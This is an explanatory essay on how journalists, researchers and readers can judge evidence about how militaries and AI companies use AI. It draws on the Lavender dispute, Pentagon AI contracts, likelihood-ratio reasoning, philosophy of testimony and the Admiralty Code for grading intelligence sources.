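# How outsiders can reliably learn how opaque organizations use AI

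## What outsiders want to know, and what counts as evidence

Outsiders can seldom observe how armies, security agencies, cloud companies and AI laboratories use artificial intelligence. Journalists, researchers, courts and human rights groups try to find out, and their findings often conflict with what the organizations say. The best-known dispute concerns Lavender, a software tool of the Israeli military (IDF). Abraham (2024), in *‘Lavender’*, cited six Israeli intelligence officers who said that the tool marked people in Gaza for bombing and that human checks could take about 20 seconds. The IDF told the Guardian that the tool is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence.

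### Six questions in place of one

These look like a yes and a no to a single question: does the IDF use AI to choose whom to bomb? But that question packs several facts together, and so does any question of the form "does this organization use AI for X?" Unpacked, it becomes six deployment questions:

1. Did the organization seek such a system?
2. Did it acquire one, whether by buying it, building it or accepting it free of charge?
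3. Did anyone install it where the relevant staff could reach it?
4. Do those staff use it?
5. For what task?
6. How closely do people check its output before they act on it?

Suppose a border agency invites companies to offer software that scores travellers on how likely they are to be smuggling. It signs a contract for a package with a scoring tool and a translation tool. Technicians install the package at two of the agency's forty crossings. At one, nobody logs in. At the other, officers ignore the scores and use the package to translate messages on seized phones. An interpreter checks every translation for the first month and one in fifty after that.

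A newspaper would be right to report that the border agency has bought AI to score travellers, and a spokesman would be right to reply that no officer scores travellers with AI. A campaigner who concluded from the contract that scoring had begun would be wrong, as would a minister who told parliament that AI plays no part in the agency's work. None of these four statements mentions that interpreters check only one translation in fifty, the fact that would matter most to a traveller whose message was mistranslated.

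The questions run roughly in order of time, but the answer to a later one can be yes even if the answer to an earlier one is no. A clerk who pastes a case file into a public chatbot is using AI that the office never sought or acquired. An army that writes its own software may have no purchase for outsiders to find. Each answer also applies only to a particular period. The officers who spoke to Abraham mainly described the first weeks of the war in Gaza, and an account that was accurate for October 2023 could be wrong by the following spring.

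In *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the war crimes researcher Christopher Elliott analyzed the Lavender dispute in much this way. He argued that the two sides agree on more than their tone suggests, since both accept that the tool gathers data about people and presents some of them as being of interest, and that a human signs off before a strike. They disagree about what happens in between. To reconcile the two accounts, he suggested that the military describes how the tool and the procedure are supposed to work, while the officers describe what their colleagues did with the tool under pressure.

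This sorting is useful, but it probably overstates the agreement. The IDF also denied having any AI system that identifies militants or predicts who is one, so the tool's task is in dispute as well as the checking. The tool's existence and its use by analysts are no longer in dispute. *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film* (Ben Kimon, 2026) reports that the military, replying to a 2026 documentary, said Lavender is a database that "assists intelligence analysts". The remaining dispute is over the last two questions on the list, which are also the hardest for outsiders to answer.

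### Why outsiders cannot simply look

Secrecy laws prevent outsiders from learning much of what they want to know. Governments classify military and intelligence work and can prosecute people who disclose it. Even where the public has a legal right to records, that right has exceptions. The US Freedom of Information Act entitles anyone to request federal records, but agencies can withhold properly classified material and trade secrets. Biddle (2026) recounts in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* that The Intercept, an American news organization, had to sue under the Act to see the Pentagon's contracts with four AI companies. It obtained more than 400 pages, many of them heavily redacted.

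Trade secrets are protected because companies have their own reasons for secrecy. A rival who read a full contract would learn the price, the technical design and the weaknesses the customer complained about. Organizations also fear liability. An army that published a targeting tool's error rate would give future prosecutors a figure to use, and a company that confirmed a forbidden use of its product would have to explain why it had not stopped it. Organizations rarely give this fear as their reason for silence, so outsiders can only guess from incentives how much it matters in any one case.

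Sometimes the company that supplies the system does not know the answer either. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, supplies a version called Claude Gov to the US Department of Defense (which the present administration calls the Department of War). Their dispute over Anthropic's refusal to permit mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare went to court. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, lists as undisputed that these limits are purely contractual. Anthropic cannot enforce them technically or directly see how the department uses the model. Claude Gov records a risk score for each prompt a user types, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.

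Microsoft also cannot see everything that some of its customers do with its products, so even a review in good faith could miss harmful use. After employees and members of the public raised concerns about Gaza, Microsoft (2025) announced that its reviews had found no evidence that anyone had used its cloud and AI services to harm people there. It acknowledged that it cannot see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what Israel's defence ministry does in other companies' clouds, and that its reviews covered neither. It opened a further review in August 2025, after the Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was storing intercepted phone calls on Microsoft's servers.

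Noah Sylvia, an analyst at the British defence think tank RUSI, wrote in RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims about Lavender unless the military gives full access to its systems. No such access is expected, so outsiders have to rely on information they get in other ways.

### Four kinds of evidence

Leaked testimony and documents come from insiders who choose to talk or hand something over, usually against the organization's wishes. The documentary *NAZA*, which premiered in September 2026, consists almost entirely of such testimony. Its makers filmed Israeli intelligence officers and soldiers on Tel Aviv rooftops at night, hid their faces in the dark and altered their voices. These precautions were justified, as Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* reports that the army's chief of staff responded by promising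 to examine legal action over the film and the people involved in it.

Some leaks are accidents. In May 2024, researchers at Human Rights Watch found what appeared to be operational data in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website. The data included population figures, troop presence and a running count of attacks for each of the 620 blocks into which the military had divided Gaza.

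Organizations make official statements when somebody asks, or when a court or legislature demands an answer. The IDF, for example, described Lavender in reply to a newspaper's questions. Officials also speak when nobody is accusing them of anything, and what they say then can be more informative. In February 2023, eight months before the war, the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence division, gave a presentation describing a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch, which drew on the presentation, believes the tool was Lavender or a closely related system.

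Procurement records exist because public bodies have to account for the money they spend. They include notices of what an agency wants to buy, contracts, and contract amendments. Agencies publish some of these records routinely and release others only when a requester forces them to. The Pentagon documents that Biddle described cover July 2025 agreements with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The companies were to build prototypes for purposes ranging from logistics to "warfighting". The Pentagon's and Google's announcements at the time contained little of this detail. One contract reflects OpenAI's deployment on classified networks. When Biddle wrote, The Intercept was still waiting for the equivalent documents on the other three companies.

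Open-source imagery means satellite, aerial, drone or ground pictures that anyone can obtain or buy. Most of it is made for reasons unrelated to the investigation. Satellite operators photograph whole regions on a schedule and sell the pictures, and people on the ground film what happens in front of them. The organization under study has less control over this material than over its own press statements, although it can still hide things indoors.

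Human Rights Watch studied four Israeli military tools, including Lavender, using public statements, press reports, interviews and the data mistakenly posted on a website. It still could not document when and where the military was using the tools, or how much officers also relied on other intelligence. A study can draw on a lot of evidence and still have almost none on a particular question, and readers need a way to tell when this has happened.

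### How much a piece of evidence should move anyone

Probability theory supplies a short rule for this. It works with odds. Odds of 1 to 4 on a claim mean one chance that it is true for every four that it is false, which is a probability of 20 percent. The prior odds are the odds that someone gives the claim before counting the new evidence. The likelihood ratio is the number of times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the two gives the posterior odds, the odds after counting the evidence:

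posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

In the example of the invented border agency, the claim is that officers at a certain crossing score travellers with the software. If one in five crossings with the package installed do this, the prior odds are 1 to 4. Then a training timetable for the crossing comes to light, with a session on reading risk scores. If 60 percent of the crossings that score travellers run such a session, and 10 percent of the others run one because it came with the contract, the likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 10, or 6. The posterior odds are then 6 to 4, a probability of 60 percent.

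Counting cases shows why the rule works. Of 100 crossings with the package, officers score travellers at 20 and do not at the other 80. The session runs at 12 of the 20 and at 8 of the 80. So 20 crossings have the session on their timetable, and officers score travellers at 12 of them.

People will disagree about the prior. Someone who thought such scoring was rare, and began at odds of 1 to 20, would end at 6 to 20, a probability of about 23 percent. But if the two observers agree on the likelihood ratio, both multiply their odds by six after seeing the timetable. They can then discuss what border agencies are generally like separately from what a timetable shows, two questions that people often confuse in real disputes.

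In practice nobody knows these percentages, and a figure such as 6 is a rough judgment. The ratio is still useful because calculating it requires estimating both how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true and how likely it would be if the claim were false. When weighing evidence, most people consider the first but less often the second. Evidence that is equally likely either way has no weight. If 90 percent of crossings have new cameras over the gate whether or not anyone scores travellers, a photograph of new cameras has a likelihood ratio of 1, and prior odds of 1 to 4 stay at 1 to 4.

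Evidence can be overwhelming to look at and still not show whether an organization used AI. Ben Daniel (2026), in *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible*, cited a United Nations satellite analysis which found that by July 2025 the war had damaged or destroyed roughly 193,000 buildings in Gaza, about 78 percent of all structures there. This is very strong evidence of the scale of destruction, but it is close to worthless as evidence that software selected the targets, because an army that picked its targets by hand, or hardly picked them, could have left the same ruins. Ben Daniel's own article contains a rival explanation, that pilots were told to bomb with little regard for targets, which they could have done without AI. It opens with a press account of a cabinet meeting some 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff said the army lacked 5,000 approved targets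 and Prime Minister Netanyahu answered, "I don't care about targets."

A count of targets is much duller evidence, but better. From the Israeli air force's announcements, which gave a total of 3,600 targets for the first 100 hours of its campaign, Elliott calculated a rate of 36 an hour. He estimated that perhaps ten military lawyers were on duty at once and judged careful review at that pace implausible. Cox, a former military lawyer, objected in a comment under the article that not every target file needs a lawyer's review. Elliott also acknowledged that the military had probably validated some targets beforehand. A high strike rate is more probable if the checking was hasty, but a careful staff with a long list of validated targets could also have produced it. The likelihood ratio is therefore above 1, but its size depends on how many of the 3,600 targets were on that list, which Elliott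 did not know.

A likelihood ratio applies to a piece of evidence and a specific claim, so one document can be strong evidence on one of the six questions and irrelevant to another. Biddle (2026), in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, reported another finding from the Freedom of Information lawsuit: the US military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates", meaning one that seldom declines a user's request. A buyer who did not want such a tool would hardly ever put those words in its paperwork, so they nearly settle what the Pentagon sought. They are weaker evidence that it acquired one, since suppliers do not always deliver what a customer asks for. They have almost no bearing on whether an officer reads the tool's answers before acting on them.

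## When is it reasonable to believe what someone says?

Leaks and official statements are mostly what philosophers call testimony, meaning any statement that someone offers as true, in or out of court. Few philosophers doubt that people learn from testimony. They mainly disagree about how and when people do, as Gelfert explains in *Testimony* (2018). Abraham's article on Lavender is a hard case because six unnamed officers and an army gave different accounts, and readers can question neither side.

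### Earned trust and default trust

Reductionists hold that a hearer needs reasons to trust a speaker other than the speaker's own word. They are called reductionists because they think trust in testimony reduces to trust in perception, memory and inference. Discussions of the view usually start with David Hume, who argued in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748) that people believe witnesses because they have found by experience that reports usually match the facts.

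Anti-reductionists hold that a hearer can reasonably believe testimony by default and needs reasons only to doubt it. Hume's contemporary Thomas Reid took this view, and C. A. J. Coady and Tyler Burge are its best-known modern defenders. Under Burge's Acceptance Principle, people may accept what someone presents to them as true if they understand it and have no stronger reason not to.

Elizabeth Fricker gave the modern case for the reductionists in *Against Gullibility* (1994). She argues that false statements are common, and on some subjects very common, so a hearer cannot infer that a statement is true merely because someone made it. What a speaker asserts will be true if she is sincere, meaning that she believes it, and competent, meaning that her sincere statements on this subject would be true. A hearer therefore has to assess both her sincerity and her competence.

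To judge sincerity, Fricker requires only that the hearer stay alert enough to notice any signs of lying or confusion. If there are none, the hearer may take the speaker to be sincere. The hearer may assume competence in the same way, but only on everyday matters that people are nearly always right about, such as where they work or what they had for breakfast. On anything harder, the hearer needs to know something specific about the speaker's abilities and circumstances. By this standard, a hearer who notices no warning signs can believe an officer who says that he worked in a targeting unit. If the officer also gives the error rate of the unit's software, the hearer needs to know how he could have learned it.

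The best argument against reductionism is that nobody has enough evidence to meet its standard. Coady made this argument against Hume. If "experience" means one person's own experience, nobody has checked more than a small fraction of what others have told them. Most people have only other people's word for their own date of birth. If it means the shared experience of humanity, people know about that through testimony, so the argument is circular. Reid also argued that if trust came from experience, it would start weak and grow, but small children trust more than adults do.

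Fricker agrees that nobody could justify all their testimonial beliefs without relying on any of them, since infants have to trust others to learn a language. But she denies that anybody needs to. An adult who hears a claim only has to decide whether to trust this speaker on this occasion. She can use everything she already knows, including what she learned from other people, as long as she doesn't rely on the word of the speaker she is assessing. Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggests that even the child may be better placed than Coady supposed, because early talk is mostly about things in view, and a child can see that the person talking about the cat is looking at it.

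This seems an adequate answer to Coady. Fricker's position is weaker on whether people can do the monitoring she asks of them. Michaelian (2010), in *In defence of gullibility*, concluded from the psychology of lie detection that monitoring a speaker is about as reliable as trusting blindly. He was not fully pessimistic, because research has found that people outside the laboratory mostly catch lies later, from third parties or physical evidence. This is encouraging for readers of leaks, who cannot watch the source's face but would probably learn little from it if they could.

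Default trust also has a difficulty, which Goldman illustrates with two examples. In the first, a stranger in the street states a sophisticated theorem, and it matters a great deal whether the stranger is a mathematics professor or a nine-year-old. In the second, a man beside a parked car describes the passing traffic to a driver whose eyes are closed. The driver then looks up and sees that the man is blindfolded. Goldman allows that Burge can handle both cases by treating the child's age and the blindfold as reasons that cancel the default. But then whether it is reasonable to believe a speaker depends almost entirely on what the hearer knows about the speaker, which is what reductionists already held.

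Burge's argument for the default does not depend on experience. He argues that intelligible speech comes from a rational being and that reason is directed at truth, so intelligible speech is a sign of truth unless something has gone wrong. *Sincerity and the Reliability of Testimony* (Graham 2018) raises three doubts about this argument. The obvious objection is that a rational person can have excellent reasons to lie. This matters far more when the speaker is defending a military programme, or hopes to end one, than when a stranger gives directions to the station.

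Jennifer Lackey argues that each camp overlooks either the speaker or the hearer. In one of her cases, a man has every reason to trust a friend, who tells him that a certain acquaintance knows all about birds. The man therefore has good reasons to believe what the acquaintance tells him about birds, but he does not gain knowledge, because the acquaintance is unreliable on the subject and happens to be right this once. In another case, a man in a forest finds what looks like a diary in English, dropped by what looks like an alien. He has no reason to disbelieve it, but he would be foolish to believe it, because he has no idea whether aliens write diaries as records, jokes or fiction. Lackey therefore requires that the speaker's statement be reliable and that the hearer have some positive reason to believe it. Christopoulos (2019), in *A Hybrid View in the Epistemology of Testimony*, objects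 that mixed positions of this kind still have the problems that motivated them.

Even so, the bird case illustrates a real danger with leaks. A journalist may carefully confirm that a source served in a certain unit, when the source is only repeating gossip about software that another unit used.

### Vouching for a claim, and vouching for a source

All of this treats a statement as evidence, like a footprint or a thermometer reading. Moran (2005), in *Getting Told and Being Believed*, argues that this misses what is special about being told something. A footprint is evidence whether or not anyone meant to leave it, but on this account, known as the assurance view, a statement gives someone a reason to believe it because the speaker openly takes responsibility for its truth. The view fits how people behave, since someone challenged on a belief can say "ask her, she told me", and has a complaint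 against her if it was false.

But liars and uninformed people give assurances too. Faulkner (2021) raises this problem in *The presumption of assurance* and answers that an assurance gives a reason to believe only once the hearer trusts it. A reader of news about secret programmes therefore still has roughly the problem Fricker left her with, which is working out whom to trust. The assurance view explains what speakers commit to when they tell people things, but how often they keep that commitment is a factual question.

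Goldberg (2013), in *Anonymous Assertions*, points out that speakers know they can lose their reputation, their friends or their job if they assert things they shouldn't. He calls these pressures the policing of assertion. They make it reasonable for a reader to trust a newspaper reporter she has never heard of, because the newspaper has a reputation to protect and will press its staff to protect it.

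Anonymity removes most of the policing of speakers and much of what hearers use to judge credibility, which Goldberg sorts into information about the speaker, the act of speaking, the content and the context. With an anonymous message, a hearer often has only the content, which helps little unless she knows the subject. He concludes that hearers have a general reason to be sceptical of anonymous claims. If two equally well-informed people receive the same claim from the same speaker, one face to face and the other in an unsigned message, it could be reasonable for only the first to believe it.

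But Goldberg had internet comments in mind, and he defines anonymity relative to an audience. The makers of *NAZA* hid their officers' identities from viewers, but the filmmakers sat on the rooftops with the officers. They could ask follow-up questions, and they would have stopped trusting an officer they caught lying. Goldberg allows for such arrangements, which he calls a "security wall". A person or group keeps the speaker's identity secret, passes on only claims that deserve belief, and answers for them. He thinks that where this works, an anonymous claim can be as worthy of belief as a signed one.

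A journalist's report vouches only for the claims the journalist takes responsibility for. A reporter who writes that officers approved targets in 20 seconds is responsible for that figure. If the reporter writes instead that an officer said so, the reporter is responsible only for whether the officer exists, held the post described and spoke those words. The report may then be accurate even if the figure is wrong, because only the officer vouched for the figure, and readers have no way to hold the officer accountable for it. Similarly, spokespeople vouch for an organization whose work they may not have seen. Journalists also benefit from publishing a striking story, as well as from a reputation for accuracy.

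Readers can also learn some of what anonymity hides without learning the source's name. In *Anonymity and Testimonial Warrant*, Matheson (2004) borrows a list of ways to identify a person from the sociologist Gary Marx, but sets aside names and pseudonyms because they bear on trustworthiness only through what else they reveal. The useful facts are where the person was, how they have behaved before, which groups they belong to, and whether they carry some token of membership, such as a uniform or a password. The description "an intelligence officer who approved strikes in October 2023" gives readers several of these facts, while "a person familiar with the matter" gives them almost none.

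### How surprising may a report be?

A good source can still tell a story that is hard to believe. Writing about miracles, Hume proposed believing a witness only if the falsehood of the testimony would be ["more miraculous, than the event"]. He would compare how unlikely the event was with how unlikely it was that the testimony was false, and reject the less likely possibility.

In the terms of likelihood ratios and prior odds, a report makes an event more probable than not when

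likelihood ratio of the report > odds against the event

Suppose a source says that a defence ministry lets a chatbot approve air strikes with no human involved, and a reader puts the odds against this at 200 to 1. The source is fairly good, and the reader judges that such a report would be 20 times as probable if the claim were true as if it were false. The posterior odds are 20 to 200, so the report raises the probability from about half a percent to about 9 percent. The claim still fails Hume's test because it is more likely to be false than true. If the same source had said that the ministry uses a chatbot to translate documents, and the prior odds were 1 to 1, the reader would now be about 95 percent sure.

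Fricker says a hearer should estimate how trustworthy the speaker is before considering how implausible the claim is. Otherwise, the hearer may count the claim's strangeness twice, first as a reason to distrust the speaker and then as a reason to doubt the claim.

Hume's contemporary Richard Price spotted an easy mistake in applying the test, which is to compare the odds against an event with how often the source is wrong in general. Suppose a newspaper misprints the winning number once in a hundred draws of a lottery with 10,000 tickets, and it reports that ticket 297 won. Readers should believe the report, even though the odds against ticket 297 were 9,999 to 1 and misprints are far more common than that. A misprint could have produced any of 9,999 wrong numbers, so the chance that the paper would wrongly print 297 was about one in a million. The likelihood ratio is therefore roughly 990,000,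 and the posterior odds are 99 to 1 in favour of the report.

Now suppose the editor's nephew holds ticket 297, and the paper prints his number whenever it gets the result wrong. The chance of a false report of 297 is then one in a hundred instead of one in a million, so the likelihood ratio falls to about 100 and the probability that the nephew won is about 1 percent. The paper makes errors as often as before, but this particular error is now much more likely. Similarly, when judging a leak, a source's general honesty matters less than whether someone in that position would have been likely to tell this story, rather than one of countless others, if it were false. An odd technical detail that helps nobody's case is therefore harder to explain as an invention than one that fits a campaign's message exactly.

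The philosopher of science John Earman accepts that testimony has to be weighed against prior improbability, but thinks Hume's argument against believing reports of miracles fails anyway. Hume treated uniform past experience as a full proof against any exception. If that means the exception has a probability of zero, no report can raise it, because zero multiplied by any likelihood ratio is still zero. Hume discussed an Indian prince who had never seen ice and refused to believe the first accounts of frost. If the exception's probability is merely tiny, strong testimony can overcome it, and so can enough witnesses whose errors have no common cause. Hume then has to rely on the historical claim that no miracle ever had enough witnesses of sufficient sense, learning and integrity. His defenders reply that he never meant to claim more.

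Whoever is right about Hume, it is easy to make the prince's mistake with a new technology. If no army is known to have done something before, the prior odds that one has done it now should be low but not zero, particularly when the armies in question keep such things secret.

### Choosing between people who disagree

Rules about default trust do not help someone who has heard two incompatible stories. Goldman observes that the hearer may be entitled by default to believe either speaker, but not both. He lists five kinds of evidence that a layperson can use to choose between rival experts. Readers of an anonymous leak have some evidence of each kind, though usually less than they would like and often secondhand.

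**Arguments.** In Goldman's account, a layperson can seldom judge the experts' premises, but she can watch how they debate. If one expert rebuts every point and the other rebuts none, that is some evidence that the first knows more. Goldman warns that fluency is a poor sign, because debaters and coached witnesses can acquire it without knowing the subject. In a dispute over a leak, the organization's press office can reply the same day, while the source may not dare to speak again, so an unanswered rebuttal means less than it would in a public debate.

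**Agreement.** Six officers who agree may be no better evidence than one. Goldman shows this with the case of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. However reliable the guru is, a follower's agreement adds no evidence. A second person's agreement adds evidence only if, given what the first person believes, the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. Two officers who each watched the approvals would meet this condition, but two who heard about them at the same briefing might not. Readers can rarely tell which kind of source they have, so a careful journalist tells them.

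Readers can judge a named expert by how others have appraised them, through degrees, posts and the opinion of colleagues. Nobody can look up the credentials of an unnamed officer, so readers depend on the journalist's description. Outside specialists can still judge whether the officer's account makes sense, as Elliott did with the pace of Israeli strikes, but they are then appraising the account rather than the officer.

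Goldman argues that a hearer with excellent evidence of bias in one expert and none in the other should, other things being equal, trust the second. He cites a study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38 percent of the studies with nonprofit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 percent of those sponsored by drug companies. Careless use of this rule on leaks would always favour the anonymous source, because an army's motive for denying an embarrassing story is obvious. The source may have motives too, such as a grudge, a political cause or a share in the blame, but readers see no evidence of them largely because the source is anonymous.

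**Track records.** Goldman thinks track records may be the best of the five kinds of evidence. A layperson in 2000 could not have said whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone standing there on the day will know. If an astronomer keeps getting such predictions right, laypeople can recognize her expertise without sharing it. An anonymous source who speaks once has no track record, but the reporter and the organization do. Abraham's report that Lavender existed and that intelligence staff used it can now be checked, and has held up. The 20-second claim still can't be checked, and it would be a stretch to credit it because the other report held up. A reporter can be excellent at establishing that a tool exists and still have to take an officer's word for how carefully people used it.

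Goldman's list is for experts, but most leakers are closer to eyewitnesses, whom he also discusses. A juror who did not see a crime can still find out whether each witness was there and has good eyesight. Similarly, someone judging a claim about checking can look at whether the source was in the room where people did the checking, how often, and in which months. Readers can learn this from a well-reported story even if it names no one.

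### Where the two camps end up agreeing

Matheson argues that people can give practical advice about contradicted claims from anonymous speakers before philosophers settle the dispute between reductionists and anti-reductionists. Anti-reductionists hold that people may believe what they are told until they have a reason for doubt, and a conflicting account from someone else is usually such a reason. The hearer then needs evidence that the speaker is sincere and competent, which reductionists require from the start. Matheson infers that in such cases a speaker cannot remain wholly anonymous and still give the hearer good grounds for belief. The hearer has to learn at least some facts about the speaker's position, past behaviour or membership.

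He perhaps slightly understates the difficulty. An organization's denial is a strong reason to doubt a claim only if the organization would have been less likely to deny it had it been true, and some organizations deny everything. But the anti-reductionist also has reasons to doubt a disputed leak that don't depend on the denial. The speaker has a motive, the reader cannot ask questions, and Goldberg's general reason for scepticism about unsigned claims applies.

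The camps still differ over statements that nobody has contradicted, from people with no evident motive to mislead. One example is the talk that Unit 8200's head of AI gave before the war. Burge would let the audience believe him straight away, while Fricker would want some reason to think he knew the subject, which his job supplies. They would disagree about whether to believe a stranger's unsigned online post making a technical claim that no one has bothered to deny. Burge would let a reader believe the post unless its anonymity, or something else about it, counted as a reason for doubt. Fricker would have the reader first learn something about who wrote it.

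## How intelligence analysts grade sources and reports

Intelligence officers also have to decide whether to believe people they cannot fully check, and they record their judgments using a standard system called the Admiralty Code. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) trace it to British naval intelligence in the Second World War. Each grade consists of a letter for source reliability, or how trustworthy the source's reports are in general, and a number for information credibility, or how probable the particular report is, judged by its content and other evidence. The definitions below condense the NATO version given by Ulicny, Matheus and colleagues in *Current Approaches to Automated Information Evaluation and their Applicability to Priority Intelligence*.

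| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: tried and trusted | 1 | Confirmed: certainly comes from a different source than earlier information on the subject |
| B | Usually reliable: successful before, with some doubt in particular cases | 2 | Probably true: well supported by earlier reports, but perhaps not independent of them |
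| C | Fairly reliable: used occasionally, deserves some confidence | 3 | Possibly true: little confirmation, but fits the target's known behaviour |
| D | Not usually reliable: wrong more often than not | 4 | Doubtful: tends to conflict with known behaviour |
| E | Unreliable: has proved unworthy of any confidence | 5 | Improbable: contradicts earlier reports or conflicts sharply with known behaviour |
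| F | Cannot be judged: never used before | 6 | Cannot be judged |

Analysts are supposed to choose the source's letter and the report's number separately, because a source's record doesn't determine whether a particular report is true. Suppose an informant with an excellent record reports that an army has scrapped a targeting program, but all other evidence suggests the program is growing. That report is an A5. If a known fabricator reports that the program is growing, and independent sources confirm it, the report is an E1. Calling both reports "mixed" would hide that the first is a surprise worth investigating and the second can be believed without relying on the fabricator.

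### First-time sources and novel reports

An F or a 6 means that the analyst has no basis for a grade, rather than a low grade. The letter depends on how often a source's earlier reports turned out to be true, so a first-time source has to get an F. D and E are for sources who have already given false reports. The number depends on how well a report fits what analysts already know about the target. A new report that fits the target's habits gets a 3, but one about behaviour with no known pattern gets a 6.

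This makes leaks hard to grade. Most people who leak to a journalist have never done it before, and a leak about a new technology may describe something with no known pattern. The correct grade for a leak with both problems is F6, which amounts to no assessment. Ulicny and colleagues describe a similar problem for military analysts, who now get much of their information from unfamiliar sources. They point out that nobody can infer anything if every report is an F6, and they think it unreasonable to treat all new sources as equally suspect. An officer whose service record a reporter has confirmed would get the same F as the sender of an unsigned email.

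People may also read an F, which marks an untested source, as a bad grade. Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, asked US Army captains to guess a report's missing number from its letter. Most thought the two were connected. For a source graded F, these captains judged a 6 most likely, then a 5, then a 4, and a 1 least likely. They gave a 5 ("improbable") more than twice the probability of a 1 ("confirmed").

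The NATO practice of grading each item in a report where possible, and not only the report as a whole, does help with leaks. An ordinary reader would give an F to all six officers who spoke to Abraham about Lavender. But the claim that the tool exists now deserves a 1, since the Israeli military has acknowledged it. The claim that human checks could take 20 seconds deserves a 2 at best, because readers cannot be sure the officers learned it independently, and a cautious reader might prefer a 3.

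### What happens when people use the code

In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied the grades that soldiers gave reports during a US Army field exercise. As Samet recounts, fewer than half of the reports had grades. Of those that did, 87 percent had one of the six matching grades (A1, B2, C3, D4, E5 or F6), out of 36 possible combinations. B2 alone made up 74 percent.

Samet gives a defensible reason for this, which is that when an analyst knows only who sent a report, the sender's record is the best guide to whether it is true. But then the number only repeats the letter, and a reader who treats them as two reasons for confidence counts the same evidence twice. Tucker's *From Unreliable Sources* cites a less defensible reason, suggested by Irwin and Mandel, that B2 is the safest grade for the rater because it marks a report as useful without sounding overconfident. If raters give a B2 to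 nearly every report, true or false, the likelihood ratio of a B2 is close to 1.

Baker and Mace also compared the grades given by officers on an intelligence course with the answers the school considered correct. The officers chose a different letter about 15 percent of the time and a different number about 49 percent of the time. A flow chart of simple questions did not help them.

Samet's own study tested how people interpret grades, not how they assign them. He tested 37 captains who had nearly finished an intelligence course, then tested them again two weeks later. Another 12 took part in both sessions, but he excluded them because some of their answers were incoherent, so his results probably make the code look better than it is.

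In one task, the captains imagined two reports, one predicting an attack on camp X and the other an attack on camp Y, and chose which camp was more likely to be attacked. One report had the better letter and the other the better number, such as an A3 and a C1. Across 100 such pairs, they chose the report with the better number about three times in four. In another task, they estimated the probability that a report was true for each combination of letter and number, leaving out F and 6. On average, they gave an E1 report a 75 percent chance of being true and an A5 report only 38 percent. Going from A to E lowered the probability by 28 percentage points, while going from 1 to 5 lowered it by 61.

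The captains largely agreed on the order of the grades but not on what each grade meant. When told only that a source was "fairly reliable" (grade C), some put the probability that its report was true at 40 percent and others at 80. A commander who reads a C therefore cannot tell which probability the analyst had in mind.

Individual captains gave similar probabilities in both sessions, but their answers to different tasks were not always consistent. Kelly and colleagues report that in a third of cases, captains gave the camp they had chosen a probability equal to or lower than the other camp's.

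Kelly and colleagues ran a similar test with 74 intelligence analysts, 52 of them Canadian and 22 British. Each analyst saw six grades and rated how accurate, informative and trustworthy a report with each grade would be, and how likely they would be to use it. In a second experiment, they asked 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States the same questions. In both groups, a better letter and a better number each raised the ratings, and a good number raised them more when the letter was also good.

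The analysts rated an E1 report as more likely to be accurate than an A5 report, but rated the A5 report as more trustworthy. The difference in accuracy was small, disappeared for milder conflicts such as A3 against C1, and did not appear among the public. The difference in trustworthiness appeared in all three of the analysts' comparisons and in two of the public's three. The trustworthiness question was about the information, but people seem to have answered it partly by thinking about the source. Anyone judging a leak would do better to ask whether it is true than whether it is trustworthy. Whether the analysts intended to use a report depended mainly on how accurate they thought it was.

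It is still unclear whether conflicting letters and numbers confuse people. In two small experiments with 57 participants in all, Mandel and colleagues (2023) found that answers were more stable when the letter and number agreed. But people tend to answer near 0 or 100 for grades like A1 and E5, and Mandel's scoring rule tended to record smaller errors for such answers. Kelly and colleagues used a new rule and found that the analysts were most consistent with moderately mismatched grades, such as A3, and least consistent with matching ones. When they rescored the earlier data, moderately mismatched grades again produced the most consistent answers. The new rule slightly penalizes extreme answers, though, and Kelly and colleagues call the evidence inconclusive.

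The public's answers followed much the same pattern as the analysts', but this may not mean that training makes little difference. Only 62 percent of the analysts said they knew the scales, and everyone rated grades with no report attached, so they had less to go on than someone who reads a D4 beside an actual message.

### What a letter and a number leave out

Even when applied perfectly, the code leaves out much of what a reader needs. The letter mainly summarizes a source's past performance, so it doesn't record the source's access to the fact in question. An accountant at a weapons laboratory might earn an A by supplying accurate spending figures for ten years. If she then reports the error rate of the laboratory's software, she still counts as an A source, although she may have heard the figure secondhand.

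Some facts are also much easier to report correctly than others. Ulicny and colleagues compare a source who correctly reports that a man is in a café with one who correctly reports that an army is preparing to invade. On those reports alone, both sources have perfect records. Tucker adds that an enemy can exploit this by feeding analysts a stream of true but trivial reports and then one important lie.

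The grades also leave out the source's motive. Tucker lists questions that Irwin and Mandel would have analysts ask, including what the source wants, what the source thinks the analysts hope to hear, and who might be manipulating the source. Motives also affect how much weight to give agreement between sources. The losing side in a civil war usually wants foreign help, so its members will tell foreigners that the enemy is weak, even if they have never spoken to each other. Before Israel invaded Lebanon in 1982, its intelligence service relied on Maronite Christian sources who promised that people would greet Israeli soldiers as liberators, and more promises of this kind would have added little evidence.

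The grade also doesn't show how many people a report passed through. Tucker treats reliability as the share of information that survives each step, so the shares must be multiplied to get the reliability of the whole chain. If one person passes on half of what happened, and a second passes on 90 percent of what the first one said, 45 percent of the original information survives. Readers would be misled if they took the second person's A as a grade for the whole chain.

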